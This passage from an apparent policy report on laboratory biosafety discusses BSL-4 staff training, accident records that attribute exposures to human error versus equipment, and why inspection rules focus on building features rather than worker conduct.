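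*Ebola laboratory preparedness at frontline hospitals* (2026) recommends at least two laboratory staff on each shift, one to do the test and one only to watch for safety. The hospital it describes needed eight to ten trained people to cover all shifts. Staff need regular practice under observation to become competent at putting on and removing protective clothing. Anxiety during a real case makes careful technique harder, which is a reason not to leave training until just before a suspected case arrives.

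### Exposures that nobody reports

A worker who reports an exposure at once can often get treatment before becoming ill. For example, doctors can give antibodies and a vaccine to someone exposed to rabies. They can also monitor the worker for symptoms and arrange isolation if necessary. A worker who goes home without reporting the exposure misses this care and may infect other people.

In 1994 a researcher at Yale University cleaned up a centrifuge spill of Sabiá virus, which can cause fatal haemorrhagic fever. He did not report the spill and travelled to Boston before he fell ill. He recovered and nobody else became infected, but Yale had to trace and monitor the people he had met.

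Data on human reliability in laboratories is lacking, according to *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017). The article argues that ignorance, panic or a wish to save time after an exposure can make the consequences drastically worse. Fear of blame may also discourage reporting, so managers need to make it easy to report. Under *Requirements and Process to Utilize Facility*, the rules for a BSL-3 laboratory at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, staff must call an emergency pager immediately after a known or suspected exposure. The lead scientist, the laboratory director and the safety staff must hear of it within 24 hours.

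Prompt reporting works only when workers know that something has happened. Manheim and Lewis describe routine blood tests that found signs of past infection in laboratory workers who had no known accident. Most of these infections were probably too mild to notice. Laboratories therefore also monitor workers' health. Boston University's *Disease Surveillance Plan* (2014), for instance, includes a health questionnaire for new BSL-3 and BSL-4 staff, another each year, and a medical alert card. A worker with an ordinary fever can show such a card to an outside doctor, so that the doctor considers an unusual infection.

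### How a BSL-4 worker trains

Le Duc and colleagues divide BSL-4 training into classroom teaching, practical instruction in the facility, and supervised work with live microbes. Trainees should already be able to handle infectious agents safely at BSL-2 and ideally at BSL-3.

Applicants also have to pass medical and security checks, which can take longer than the training. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) reports that in the United States the health screening generally took one to two months or longer and the background investigation took three to 24 months. The health screening included behavioural checks, partly to learn what applicants thought about laboratory safety.

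Boston University's *BSL-4 Training Plan* (2014) is one of the more detailed public programmes. The university submitted it to the city's health authority when applying for a permit. The table shows its main stages. The simulator is a mock BSL-4 laboratory with working doors and suit shower, but no microbes.

| Stage | What the trainee does | Time | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit training, in the classroom and simulator | Tests the suit, puts it on and takes it off, practises moving in it and leaving through the shower | About 40 hours | A simulated entry with set tasks |
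| Scenario training, in the classroom and simulator | Rehearses laboratory tasks, accidents and emergencies | About 40 hours | A written exam and a practical test |
| Supervised work in the BSL-4 laboratory | Watches a mentor, assists, does the task with help, then does it independently | Typically at least 25 entries and 100 hours for new staff, or 10 entries and 25 hours for experienced BSL-4 workers | Mentor and supervisor nominate the trainee, and a committee decides |

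A new worker would therefore spend at least 180 hours in training, or four and a half working weeks. Boston University still uses the simulator, according to its web page *Education & Training* (2020, updated August 2026). In one exercise, trainees in suits play the children's game Operation, using tweezers to lift small objects out of narrow holes.

The simulator lets an instructor stop an exercise to discuss it, and lets trainees practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage in a working laboratory. This practice matters because alarms help only if people respond correctly. In a risk assessment, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that the chance of someone responding wrongly to an alarm for a failed exhaust fan was about 30 times the chance of the fan failing. These figures came from a model, so they are weaker evidence than observed failures. Boston University also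 trains all its BSL-4 workers in first aid and resuscitation, because outside rescuers need time to put on suits.

The Wuhan Institute of Virology runs a similar programme at China's first BSL-4 laboratory, described in *Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory User Training Program, China* (Xia, Huang and colleagues, 2019). Trainees choose from 14 lectures of about 45 minutes each, according to their job, and must score above 90% in an exam before they start practical work. They then practise in a mock laboratory without infectious material and complete a set number of supervised entries and hours in the real one. The institute certifies staff at three grades. Green staff may enter only with a mentor, orange staff may enter independently, and red staff may also teach.

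Most of the early instructors had trained abroad, in France, the United States or Australia. BSL-4 skills have usually spread this way. Le Duc and colleagues write that a small group of scientists had traditionally trained the people they worked with and kept out those who did not suit the work.

Hours of training are a poor way to compare programmes. Under the Duke Human Vaccine Institute's *Request for BSL-3/ABSL-3 Training to Work Independently in Duke Biocontainment Facilities*, a BSL-3 trainee typically works with a mentor for 10 to 20 hours a week over three to five months. That is about 130 to 430 hours, possibly more than twice Boston's minimum for BSL-4. But Boston's trainees must already be proficient at lower levels, and the Duke total may include time spent learning skills that Boston's trainees already have.

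Le Duc and colleagues think the length of supervised work should depend on the trainee's skill and planned tasks, and they set no fixed number of hours. The mentor and the laboratory director judge whether the trainee is ready, a decision they call subjective, and some people may never qualify to work alone. This makes sense for a skill that people learn at different speeds, but it relies heavily on the director's judgement. Boston University reduces that reliance by combining minimum hours with tests and a committee's approval.

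Approval to work independently also does not cover every task. Shurtleff and colleagues describe how a qualified worker who wants to learn a new technique works under a mentor's supervision again until they are comfortable with it. At Boston University, anyone who has not worked in the BSL-4 laboratory for 90 days needs a refresher and must show they can still do their tasks. All BSL-4 workers have annual training, which may be online, and the university runs at least three emergency drills a year. Staff who perform poorly get extra training and lose access if they still do not meet the standard.

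### Two stoppages at Fort Detrick

Refresher training matters because laboratory procedures can change, as they did at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick. In May 2018 a flood ruined the decades-old steam plant that sterilised the institute's waste water. Research stopped for months while the institute developed a chemical treatment system, which required staff to change some of their laboratory procedures.

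CDC inspected the institute in June 2019 and halted its work on select agents that July. A spokeswoman for the institute told the *New York Times* that inspectors had found that staff followed the new procedures inconsistently, and had also found mechanical faults and leaks in the chemical system. She said the leaks had stayed inside the laboratory. The institute also acknowledged problems with the periodic retraining of its containment staff. CDC allowed a partial restart in November 2019 and restored full operations in March 2020.

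The building and the staff share the blame. The flood destroyed a facility feature, its replacement was faulty, and staff could no longer rely on their old habits with the new system. The institute knew that training was essential, since Wilhelmsen and Hawley, who had both worked in its safety office, had written years earlier that "biosafety is not possible without proper and extensive training". Le Duc and colleagues had also suggested new orientation sessions whenever a laboratory introduces new equipment.

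The second stoppage was at the Integrated Research Facility, a separate NIH laboratory on the same base. In April 2025 NIH halted all research there in what it called a safety stand-down. It said it did so because personnel issues among contract staff had compromised the facility's safety culture. Fox News reported an unnamed government official's allegation that one researcher had poked holes in another's protective equipment after a personal dispute. NIH's statement did not include this allegation, so the reason for the stand-down is much less well established than the findings at the Army institute.

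If the allegation is true, more technical training would not have helped much, because the person would have known what a hole in a suit could do. Inspecting and pressure-testing the suit before each entry could reveal the damage. Behavioural screening might identify some people who should not have access, and colleagues who report threats or reckless behaviour might prevent the damage.

### Whether training lowers accident rates

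Most direct measurements are of mistakes, which are far more common than infections. Garbuglia and colleagues cite experiments in which people pipetted liquid containing a fluorescent tracer to reveal stray drops. Participants made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps, and the rate varied with experience. The figures appear to come from *Rate of Errors During Routine Biological Manipulations* (2024), which Kim, Wyneken and colleagues describe as the first large-scale investigation of human reliability in biology laboratories.

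At those rates, someone who performs 200 pipetting steps in a day would make 0.2 to 5.2 errors on average. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 18% at the lower rate and over 99% at the higher one. These are not accident rates, because most errors would not infect anybody, particularly inside a cabinet. Still, a laboratory should expect mistakes even from skilled staff and plan for them.

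The pipetting results and the aerosol measurements both link experience with performance, but they do not show that training works. Careless people may leave laboratory work or fail to get approval, so an experienced group may have been more careful from the start. Experience also includes years of practice that a short course cannot provide.

Le Duc and colleagues write that the older BSL-4 laboratories had, in most instances, an exceptional safety record. Those laboratories had close personal training, but they also had strict selection, small teams and the strongest physical containment, and nobody can tell from the record alone how much each contributed to it.

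A direct comparison would be difficult because serious accidents are rare. Suppose that 2% of workers had an exposure each year and that better training halved this to 1%. These rates are only for illustration. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly this many worker-years in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 + 0.01) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,350

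A laboratory with 50 workers would take 47 years to provide enough data for one group. Under the same formula, detecting a fall from 10 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps to 5 would take only about 4,700 steps per group. Researchers would need more steps in practice, because some people make many more errors than others, but they could still finish such a trial within weeks. The trial would show whether a course reduces spills, but estimating how many infections the course prevents would also require data on how often spills lead to infection.

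## How much of the accident record is human error

Published analyses of accident records commonly put the share of human error at between two-thirds and four-fifths. But the analyses differ in what they count, and under one reasonable definition the share falls to about a fifth. Even the highest figure would not by itself show that the rules give buildings too much weight.

### American incident reports

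American laboratories must notify the government of any theft, loss or release of a select agent. Officials summarise these notifications for Congress every year, as in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021). An incident can count as a "release" in these summaries even if the agent never leaves the building, and many releases are possible exposures of staff inside the laboratory.

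Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, analysed the summaries for 2009 to 2015 and attributed 594 of 749 incidents, or 79.3%, to human error. The program used seven categories, and Klotz treated six of them as kinds of human error:

- needlesticks and other injuries from sharp objects
- dropped containers, spills and splashes
- animal bites and scratches
- work outside a cabinet or similar device
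- departures from safety procedures
- failures of, or problems with, personal protective equipment

The remaining category was mechanical or equipment failure, including defective labware. The classification of protective equipment failures is debatable, because a glove can tear through clumsiness or poor manufacture.

The share of releases attributed to human error depends partly on how failures of protective equipment are classified. The campaign group Judicial Watch published a breakdown of one year's releases from a federal report, which adds up to 193. Of these, 138 involved work outside a cabinet, 22 a failure of protective equipment, ten a needlestick or similar exposure, nine a spill, nine an equipment or mechanical failure, four an escaped animal and one a bite or scratch. On Klotz's approach, 93% were human error and 5% were equipment failure. If failures of protective equipment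 count as equipment failures instead, the shares become 82% and 16%.

The largest category also covers different problems. A researcher who ignores an available cabinet needs better supervision, while a hospital technician who opens a patient's specimen on the bench, before anyone suspects it contains a select agent, may have followed every rule. Using a cabinet for all unidentified specimens would protect the technician, but the hospital might have to buy more cabinets.

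Klotz also obtained 128 incident reports that laboratories had sent to NIH between 2004 and 2017, and classed 86 (67.2%) as human error. These reports are much more detailed, often several dozen pages long, but they cover only work with recombinant DNA, and none came from a BSL-4 laboratory.

Most incidents in the federal summaries harmed nobody. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives a total of 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010, 11 of which described infections. In 2019 the Federal Select Agent Program received 219 reports of releases and 13 of losses, and none of the releases caused illness. In another report to Congress, CDC listed 46 possible releases but only five confirmed ones, which were discovered because seven workers fell ill. For 2024, the program described the number of incidents as small and said that none had posed a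 significant risk to public health or agriculture. Klotz's 79.3% therefore mainly describes possible exposures, and actual infections could have different causes.

### Infections worldwide

The most cited global figure comes from *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), which attributes 69.3% of 309 cases to procedural errors. The cases are 309 infected people identified in 94 reports, and the paper counts 16 escapes separately. Garbuglia and colleagues instead describe the cases as 309 incidents that include both infections and escapes.

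Ross and Harper (2023) make another misreading in *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, a paper from the think tank Chatham House. They say that procedural errors made up nearly 70% of the known causes, but that figure is a share of all cases, including the 13.3% for which the cause was unknown or not stated. As a share of known causes, it would be about 80%.

Counting people gives a single large outbreak a lot of weight. About 214 of the 309 infections were procedural, and 150 of those were with *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning. One American outbreak accounted for 109 people in 38 states, mainly students in teaching laboratories and employees of clinical laboratories. Excluding all 154 cases of *Salmonella* Typhimurium leaves 155 people and lowers the procedural share from about 69% to about 41%.

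These infections are also weak evidence about high containment. Over 80% of them involved Risk Group 2 agents, which laboratories usually handle at BSL-2, and only three people caught a Risk Group 4 agent. The headline percentage comes mostly from laboratories that never had the building features in dispute.

The definitions also bias the count towards human error. Blacksell and colleagues counted any "identified or suspected" breach of procedure, including poor training and the wrong choice of protective equipment. Needlesticks, spills, splashes, broken vials and bites had their own categories, but equipment failure did not. An infection caused by a failed cabinet fan would have had to go under one of the human categories or unknown causes. The study therefore cannot show how often equipment failures infect people.

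For escapes, they did allow for engineering failures, classing ten of the 16 as procedural and one, the Pirbright outbreak, as engineering. They recorded no cause for the other five. The procedural group includes the discovery of old smallpox vials in cold storage at NIH, where staff had failed to keep track of stock for decades. It also includes the infection of a student in Singapore with the SARS virus in 2003. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the student had too little training in BSL-3 procedures, but investigators also found missing or defective equipment and problems with the air filters, which the single label "procedural" leaves out.

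A similar review reached a very different result. Bang, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development*, found 338 infections in reports published between 2011 and 2020. They attributed 6% to needlesticks, 3% to splashes and 6% to other human errors, and classed the incident that caused the infection as unknown in 84%. *Salmonella* accounts for about half the infections in both reviews, so much of the difference probably comes from how the reviewers classified the *Salmonella* outbreaks. In those outbreaks, investigators could suspect poor hygiene but could seldom trace each person's mistake.

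*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) compiles 250 reports of 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. It identifies needlesticks and ineffective use of protective equipment or containment as major risk factors, but describes most causes as unknown or under-reported.

### Canada's mandatory reports

Canada has better data because every licensed laboratory must report exposures to agents in Risk Groups 2 to 4, and a laboratory can name several root causes for one incident. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) analysed 361 confirmed exposure incidents from 2016 to 2022. These incidents affected 781 people, 25 of whom had a suspected or confirmed infection.

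Laboratories cited 863 root causes. Problems with standard operating procedures made up 24%, human factors 21%, equipment 13%, management and oversight 11%, training 11%, communication 10% and other causes 9%. The share attributed to people on these same forms is 21% if only "human factors" is counted, but 78% if procedures, management, training and communication are added, which is close to Klotz's figure for the United States.

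The categories also overlap. In the Canadian scheme, set out in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023), a worker's departure from a procedure could come under either human factors or standard operating procedures. The procedures category also covers cases where a worker follows written instructions exactly but the instructions are wrong for the task, so better technique would not have helped.

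The wording of the reporting form affects the results. In March 2018, the Canadian authorities added questions with specific examples of human factors. Human factors made up 9% of citations in 2016, 13% in 2017 and 22% in 2018. Laboratory staff probably did not become much more careless within a year, and Balbontin and colleagues suggest that the examples helped people recognise their own part in an incident.

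Equipment appears more important when investigators look for root causes. On the Canadian forms, laboratories also record the type of event, such as a spill or a sharps injury. Equipment made up only 5% of the event types recorded but 13% of the root causes, or 114 citations. If no laboratory cited equipment twice for the same incident, equipment contributed to nearly a third of incidents. Some events that looked like slips must therefore have involved a device that failed, needed better quality control or was wrong for the job.

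In Canada's figures for 2022, the ranking of dangers also depends on whether one counts incidents or people. Abalos and colleagues counted 40 incidents and 93 exposed people, but a single incident with *Brucella melitensis*, which causes brucellosis, exposed 47 of them. Sharps and procedural problems were the most common types of event, at 24% each. Yet 73 of the 93 people were exposed by inhalation, and only 11 through a needle or other sharp object.

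The table sets out the main datasets.

| Source | Period | Unit counted | Total | Share attributed to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz, select-agent reports | 2009–2015 | Incident reports | 749 | 79.3% |
| Klotz, NIH reports | 2004–2017 | Incident reports involving recombinant DNA | 128 | 67.2% |
| Blacksell and colleagues, infections | 2000–2021 | Infected people | 309 | 69.3% procedural, plus needlesticks, spills and similar accidents |
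| Blacksell and colleagues, escapes | 2000–2021 | Escapes | 16 | Ten procedural, one engineering, five not stated |
| Bang and colleagues | 2011–2020 | Infected people | 338 | About 15%, with 84% unknown |
| Balbontin and colleagues | 2016–2022 | Root causes cited for 361 incidents | 863 | 21% on a narrow definition, 78% on a broad one |

### Gryphon Scientific's risk model

A risk model can estimate the chance of failures that accident reports rarely capture. The best-known attempt came after the White House imposed a moratorium in 2014 on some "gain-of-function" research, which alters viruses in ways that may make them more dangerous. NIH hired Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of this work on influenza and coronaviruses. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) compared the risk of working with modified strains with the risk of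 working with natural ones.

Gryphon identified human error as the main source of the risk. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) give three reasons in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents*: most plausible routes to an infection or a release begin with a human mistake, people fail more often than equipment does, and mistakes after an exposure can make its consequences much worse.

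Their example of the second reason compares the chance of an exhaust fan failing with the chance of somebody responding wrongly to the alarm if it does. In the model, the median chance of the fan failing was 1.5 orders of magnitude lower, a factor of about 32.

For the human side of this comparison, Gryphon borrowed error rates for similar mistakes in other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. It had found only one source of measurements from a biological setting, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. The laboratory rate could be several times higher or lower than the borrowed ones, since a nuclear operator responding to an alarm may have rehearsed the response many times, while a microbiologist may be working with an open culture in two pairs of gloves. A difference of that size would not reverse a ratio of 32, but it makes the exact number unreliable.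 Because so much data was missing, Gryphon gave only relative risks, although its client had asked for absolute ones.

Klotz objected that the mandatory incident reports do contain enough data to quantify human error. They are enough to calculate its share of reported incidents, but a model needs a rate, such as wrong responses per 1,000 alarms, and incident reports do not normally count the occasions when nothing went wrong. Ritterson and Casagrande also thought the American reporting systems were too incomplete and inconsistent to provide any usable statistics.

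One of their findings supports the critics of building-centred rules more directly than the accident percentages do. They found that earlier public risk assessments for high-containment laboratories included detailed measurements of mechanical failure, but either left out human error or used a single flat rate for every kind of mistake. The assessors had studied the equipment far more closely than they had studied the staff, though this does not show that the equipment was less important.

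### Why a high share does not settle the argument

Accident records leave out the accidents that barriers prevented. This is the main problem with arguing that, because human error causes most accidents, the rules should put more weight on conduct and less on buildings.

Suppose that workers spill cultures 1,000 times, 990 times inside a cabinet and ten times on an open bench, and that the cabinets contain everything. The record would show ten exposures, all from work outside a cabinet, and an analyst would class all ten as human error. But without the cabinets there might have been 1,000 exposures. As cabinets work better, people cause a larger share of the accidents that remain.

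Infections with the most dangerous agents are few. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that stricter requirements for facilities handling Risk Group 3 and 4 agents may have reduced infections, partly by limiting how many people could be exposed. Their data don't show how much of any reduction came from better protection and how much from a smaller workforce.

Calculating an accident rate requires a count of the people or tasks among which the accidents occurred. About 10,600 Americans had approval to work with select agents in 2010. If that number had been constant, the 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010 would amount to about 0.9 a year for every 100 workers, and the 11 reports of infection to about 1.5 a year for every 10,000. These rates are rough because the workforce changed and some reports may have come from laboratories without approved staff.

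Comparing causes requires more specific figures, such as the number of injections given or the hours a fan ran, and nobody collects them nationally. Canada calculates its rates per 100 licences because it has no count of the people working under each one. The technicians exposed in 2022 had a median of nine years' experience, but without the median for all Canadian technicians, that figure can't show whether experience protects against exposure.

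Under-reporting is a further problem, even where reporting is compulsory. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists 71 events, only three of which had been found by an earlier review of the medical literature. A campaign group's requests for official records also turned up incidents missing from the select-agent summaries for the same years. One reason is that workers fear blame, but laboratories may also fear losing money, and governments may fear embarrassment.

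This could bias the percentages in either direction. People have a reason to conceal their own mistakes, which would make human error look rarer than it is. But workers usually notice a needlestick, while a small aerosol leak may go unnoticed, which would make equipment failure look rarer than it is.

The infections in Klotz's NIH reports suggest that causes often go undetected. He found 11 relevant infections, including latent tuberculosis, and could confirm human error in only three. In the other eight, neither the worker nor the laboratory knew how the infection had happened. Klotz thinks human error was probably involved in many of these too, but he accepts that nobody will ever know. Human error was confirmed in 27% of the infections, compared with 67% of all the incidents in the same reports.

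### What "human error" covers

An error is often only the last step in a sequence that other people set up, and retraining the worker would leave the earlier causes in place. Ross and Harper note that senior decision-makers contribute when they ignore workers' concerns, do not allow the work to be done properly, or make staff afraid to report incidents. The Canadian definition of human factors also includes managers giving people too little time to do a job safely.

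Physical design also contributes to accidents. In one of Klotz's cases, a researcher closed the lid of a centrifuge onto a wrench that someone had left in its path. The wrench jumped and knocked a plate of samples onto the counter, spilling about half its contents. Klotz calls this a one-off error that would be difficult to anticipate. But a tool left near a moving lid is a familiar hazard in other workplaces, and a fixed holder for the wrench might have prevented the spill without requiring anyone to be more attentive.

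Several of his own remedies are changes of equipment. He suggests carts for carrying items that people might otherwise drop, and blunt plastic needles for moving liquid between containers, since only injections into animals require sharp metal ones. These safer tools would reduce incidents in his human-error categories, so the category in which an accident is recorded does not determine which kind of remedy would work best.

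Klotz argues that good design cannot eliminate human error, but he also doubts that training would reduce it much, because the laboratories in the NIH reports described diligent training and still had infections. He does not conclude that laboratories should shift their effort from buildings to training. For the most dangerous influenza research, he wants special BSL-4 or upgraded BSL-3 laboratories where staff stay on site until it is certain that they are not infected, which would require more elaborate facilities and stricter rules for staff.

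### When two things must fail, and when one is enough

Gryphon's factor of 32 may seem to suggest that a laboratory should spend its money on alarm training before it buys a better fan. A simple calculation shows why this does not follow. The numbers are only for illustration. Suppose that harm occurs only if the exhaust fan fails and somebody then responds wrongly to the alarm. Let the chance of a fan failure in a year be 0.001, and the chance of a wrong response, once the fan has failed, be 0.03. The yearly chance of harm is:

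0.001 × 0.03 = 0.00003

The chance that the fan fails and the response is wrong is 0.001 × 0.03 = 0.00003, or three in 100,000. Halving the chance of fan failure gives 0.0005 × 0.03 = 0.000015, and halving the chance of a wrong response gives 0.001 × 0.015, which is also 0.000015. Both changes reduce the risk equally, even though a wrong response is 30 times as likely as a fan failure.

Equal absolute reductions would even favour improving the fan. Taking 0.0005 off the chance of fan failure halves the risk, while taking the same amount off the chance of a wrong response reduces the risk by less than 2%. The choice depends on what each improvement costs. Drills may be the cheapest way to halve wrong responses. Gryphon's model attributes the problem to people, but an engineering control that automatically stops the supply fan when the exhaust fan fails might do even more than drills, because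 the room would no longer depend on somebody responding correctly within seconds.

Other kinds of accident need only one mistake. Suppose the chance that someone in the same laboratory pricks a finger with a contaminated needle is 0.001 per year, and one in ten such injuries causes an infection. The yearly risk of infection from needlesticks is then 0.0001, more than three times the risk from the fan. Halving the needlesticks would cut the total risk of 0.00013 by 0.00005, while a perfect fan would cut it by 0.00003. Extra spending on ventilation would be a poor choice here, unless an airborne release would harm many more people than a needlestick.

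Accident records are more useful for identifying these single-step routes than for dividing blame between people and buildings. Sharps made up 23% of the event types in the Canadian reports from 2016 to 2022, which is enough to justify attention to needles whatever the overall share of human error.

Incomplete inactivation is another such route, and it directly affects BSL-4 laboratories. Klotz reports that the select-agent program did not routinely collect data on it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found 11 incidents beyond the ten the program had already identified. In three recent incidents, Ebola or Marburg virus left a BSL-4 laboratory for a lower level of containment. Klotz classes every failed inactivation as human error, arguing that reliable methods exist. Some failures may instead come from a method that nobody had tested properly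 for that microbe.

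## Why building features are easier to require than good practice

### What the rules and checklists contain

BMBL groups the requirements for each level under four headings: A for standard practices, B for special practices, C for safety equipment and D for facilities. The facility list for BSL-4 is long. In the sixth edition, the provision on testing the building before work starts is number 17 for cabinet laboratories and number 20 for suit laboratories, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2023) on BSL-4 verification.

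BMBL is advisory, but the select-agent regulations give it legal force indirectly. They require a registered laboratory to have containment "sufficient" for its agents, and advise it to consider following BMBL when writing its biosafety plan. Inspectors use checklists based on the manual, and these are a better guide than the manual itself to what a laboratory must show.

The table counts the items in three lists that apply to BSL-4: CDC's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Suit Laboratories*, the yearly and routine tasks in the verification policy, and Garbuglia and colleagues' list of what certifiers may examine at BSL-4 in addition to their BSL-3 checks. Each main item counts once, in the column for what an inspector would mostly have to examine. An instruction to wear a suit or use a cabinet counts as safety equipment. The last column covers everything else people do, including training,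 supervision and record-keeping.

| List | Items | Building and fixed systems | Safety equipment and its use | Other conduct and management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC checklist for suit laboratories | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Select-agent verification policy | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Extra certification checks at BSL-4 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

Building features dominate all three lists, but the number of items is a poor measure of importance. On CDC's checklist, a hands-free sink is one item, and so is the rule that staff handle infectious agents only inside a cabinet or similar device. That rule governs almost everything a worker does all day. Another item covers the airlock, the suits, the spare air compressors, their alarms and the emergency air supply. A building also has many separate parts to list, while one sentence can cover a whole area of technique.

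Editing a document can change a count of its provisions without changing what laboratories do. According to a Michigan State University presentation, the editors moved common items into Part A in the sixth edition and removed "should" and "must" from the recommendations. CDC's checklist restores "must" for some features, such as the chemical shower.

The zeros in the last column also partly reflect how regulators divide their work. The verification policy is about facilities, so we wouldn't expect it to cover supervision. In 2012 APHIS and CDC, the two agencies that run the select-agent program, had separate checklists for training, records and incident response. The lists therefore show that inspectors check the building in great detail, but not that they neglect conduct.

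### From the drawings to the yearly tests

Approval of a BSL-4 laboratory starts with its design, because moving a duct on a drawing is much cheaper than moving it in a finished building. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, there are no universally agreed criteria for building high-containment laboratories or validating their structure, so designers rely on national and professional guidance. The University of California, for example, based its verification standard for BSL-3 laboratories partly on BMBL, NIH's design manual and an American engineering standard for testing ventilation.

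Once the building is finished, engineers commission it by running its systems to show that they work as designed before any microbes arrive. The select-agent program requires documented tests of the ventilation at this stage. The laboratory must repeat them every 365 days and after making any major change or fixing a major problem. Major changes include repairing a fan, reprogramming the control system and connecting another cabinet to the exhaust duct.

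The most demanding tests simulate failures:

- Technicians stop a supply or exhaust fan and check that the standby fan takes over.
- They cut the normal power, so that the backup supply has to start automatically.
- They switch back to normal power, which can also disturb the balance between the fans.

Throughout these tests, air must not flow outward across the containment boundary. The laboratory can show this with the pressure readings its control system records.

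The Federal Select Agent Program's older policy for BSL-3 has a particularly clear pass mark. The ventilation passes as long as laboratory air does not leave the containment barrier. If the laboratory's pressure briefly rises slightly above the pressure outside, staff may repeat the test with smoke, or with dry ice in water, at the foot of the closed door to see which way the air moves. Even this test involves some judgement about where the barrier lies. The program counts the anteroom as inside the barrier, so a laboratory does not fail if its air flows into the anteroom. If the program drew the boundary at the inner door, the same building could fail.

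Each year, staff also recalibrate the pressure gauges, test every alarm, certify the cabinets and check the quality of the air supplied to the suits. They test the decontamination systems with biological indicators, which contain hardy microbes that the treatment should kill. Between these checks, they look for cracks in the walls and test the interlocks that stop one fan when another fails. To check for leaks, they can seal the room, change its pressure and measure how quickly the pressure returns to normal.

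A laboratory must also submit its biosafety plan when it first registers and each time it renews. Inspectors then mark each item on their checklists "yes", "no" or "not applicable". One item on the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Biosafety* is that the laboratory has verified and documented its ventilation after major changes. The inspector checks this item by reading the record of a test that somebody else carried out.

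Canada's main standard, the *Canadian Biosafety Standard*, separates requirements for physical containment from requirements for operational practice. This makes it harder for a laboratory to present an impressive building as evidence of good practice, because an inspector must also assess the operational requirements. BMBL makes a similar distinction in its lettered headings, but the American verification policy takes its standards only from the facility heading. Separating the two kinds of requirement does not make practice easier to measure.

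Countries also differ in how often a laboratory must renew its licence. Garbuglia and colleagues report yearly renewal in Canada and the Philippines, renewal every three years in Australia, and permanent licences in England and Germany. Renewal gives regulators a regular chance to check conduct as well as equipment, although a permanent licence does not rule out inspections.

### What inspectors can measure and what they have to infer

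Inspectors rely on records for both buildings and conduct, but the building records are more direct evidence. A pressure log comes from an instrument that runs all year, and an inspector who doubts it can ask for a repeat test. A training record shows that somebody attended a course, passed an exam or completed a number of supervised entries, and the inspector has to infer from this how the person does routine work months later.

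Some conduct is easier to check because it leaves evidence. Another CDC checklist for BSL-4 covers samples that leave containment. Staff may open the inner container outside BSL-4 only if they have used a validated inactivation method, and the laboratory must have its own test data showing that the method works. An inspector can use those data to judge whether the method was adequately tested, and would notice if it had not been tested at all, but could not tell from them whether a technician followed it correctly on a particular day.

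Other rules set a clear limit that an inspector can see being broken. For example, one rule forbids work with open vessels on an open bench, so a laboratory fails if the inspector sees even one open flask there. But an inspector who sees none has learned only about the day of the visit.

A rough calculation shows how much watching it would take to detect poor technique. Suppose that a worker does something unsafe in one of every 100 procedures. The chance that an inspector who watches 20 procedures sees nothing wrong is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lapse, the inspector would have to watch n procedures, where:

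n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 300

If the worker is more careful when observed and makes half as many mistakes, the number rises to about 600. Testing a fan takes far fewer repetitions. If the controls are wired incorrectly so that the standby fan never starts, one test will reveal the fault, and an inspector's presence will not affect the result. An intermittent fault would be harder to find, which is one reason the program treats recurring ventilation failures as a major problem.

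Researchers can measure technique more efficiently with a tracer, as they did in the pipetting experiments. A regulator could require a similar test, but it would have to decide how many errors are acceptable and whether a good result with harmless dye predicts careful work with a live animal. Measuring conduct takes more effort than checking building features, and the pass mark is harder to defend.

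### The argument from ease of measurement

Critics argue that rules centre on buildings because building features are easy to specify, fund and inspect. A regulator can require a number or a specific device, such as two exhaust filters in series. Once installed, the device is still there when the inspector arrives. The laboratory's funder can pay for it from the construction budget and point to the finished result. If the laboratory does not comply, the inspector can prove it, and two inspectors will usually agree.

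Good technique is harder to check than a building feature because it varies between people and from day to day, and it can improve while an inspector is watching. The laboratory also has to pay for training again whenever staff leave or procedures change. If an inspector thinks a worker is careless, the laboratory's director can disagree, and neither may have much evidence. Over time, regulators who need clear and defensible decisions tend to add rules about buildings.

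Some steps in this argument are weaker than they look. Building features can deteriorate, so the program requires new tests every year and after every major repair. They also need continued funding, and Garbuglia and colleagues want an independent international body to assess, among other things, whether laboratories have enough money for maintenance. A feature can also pass inspection when it should fail, as with the cabinet that certifiers passed four times with a shipping cover over its filter. A requirement to install a feature is easy to enforce when a laboratory opens, but keeping the feature working depends partly on the conduct that is hard to inspect.

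Some building features are hard to inspect too. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, certifiers currently have no power to check whether a laboratory's building is structurally sound, and the leaking pipes at Pirbright were underground. Both examples suggest that regulators may focus on what is easy to test, rather than on buildings as such. Pirbright is weak evidence for this, though, because Defra's routine inspections tested none of the facilities, including the parts that would have been easy to test.

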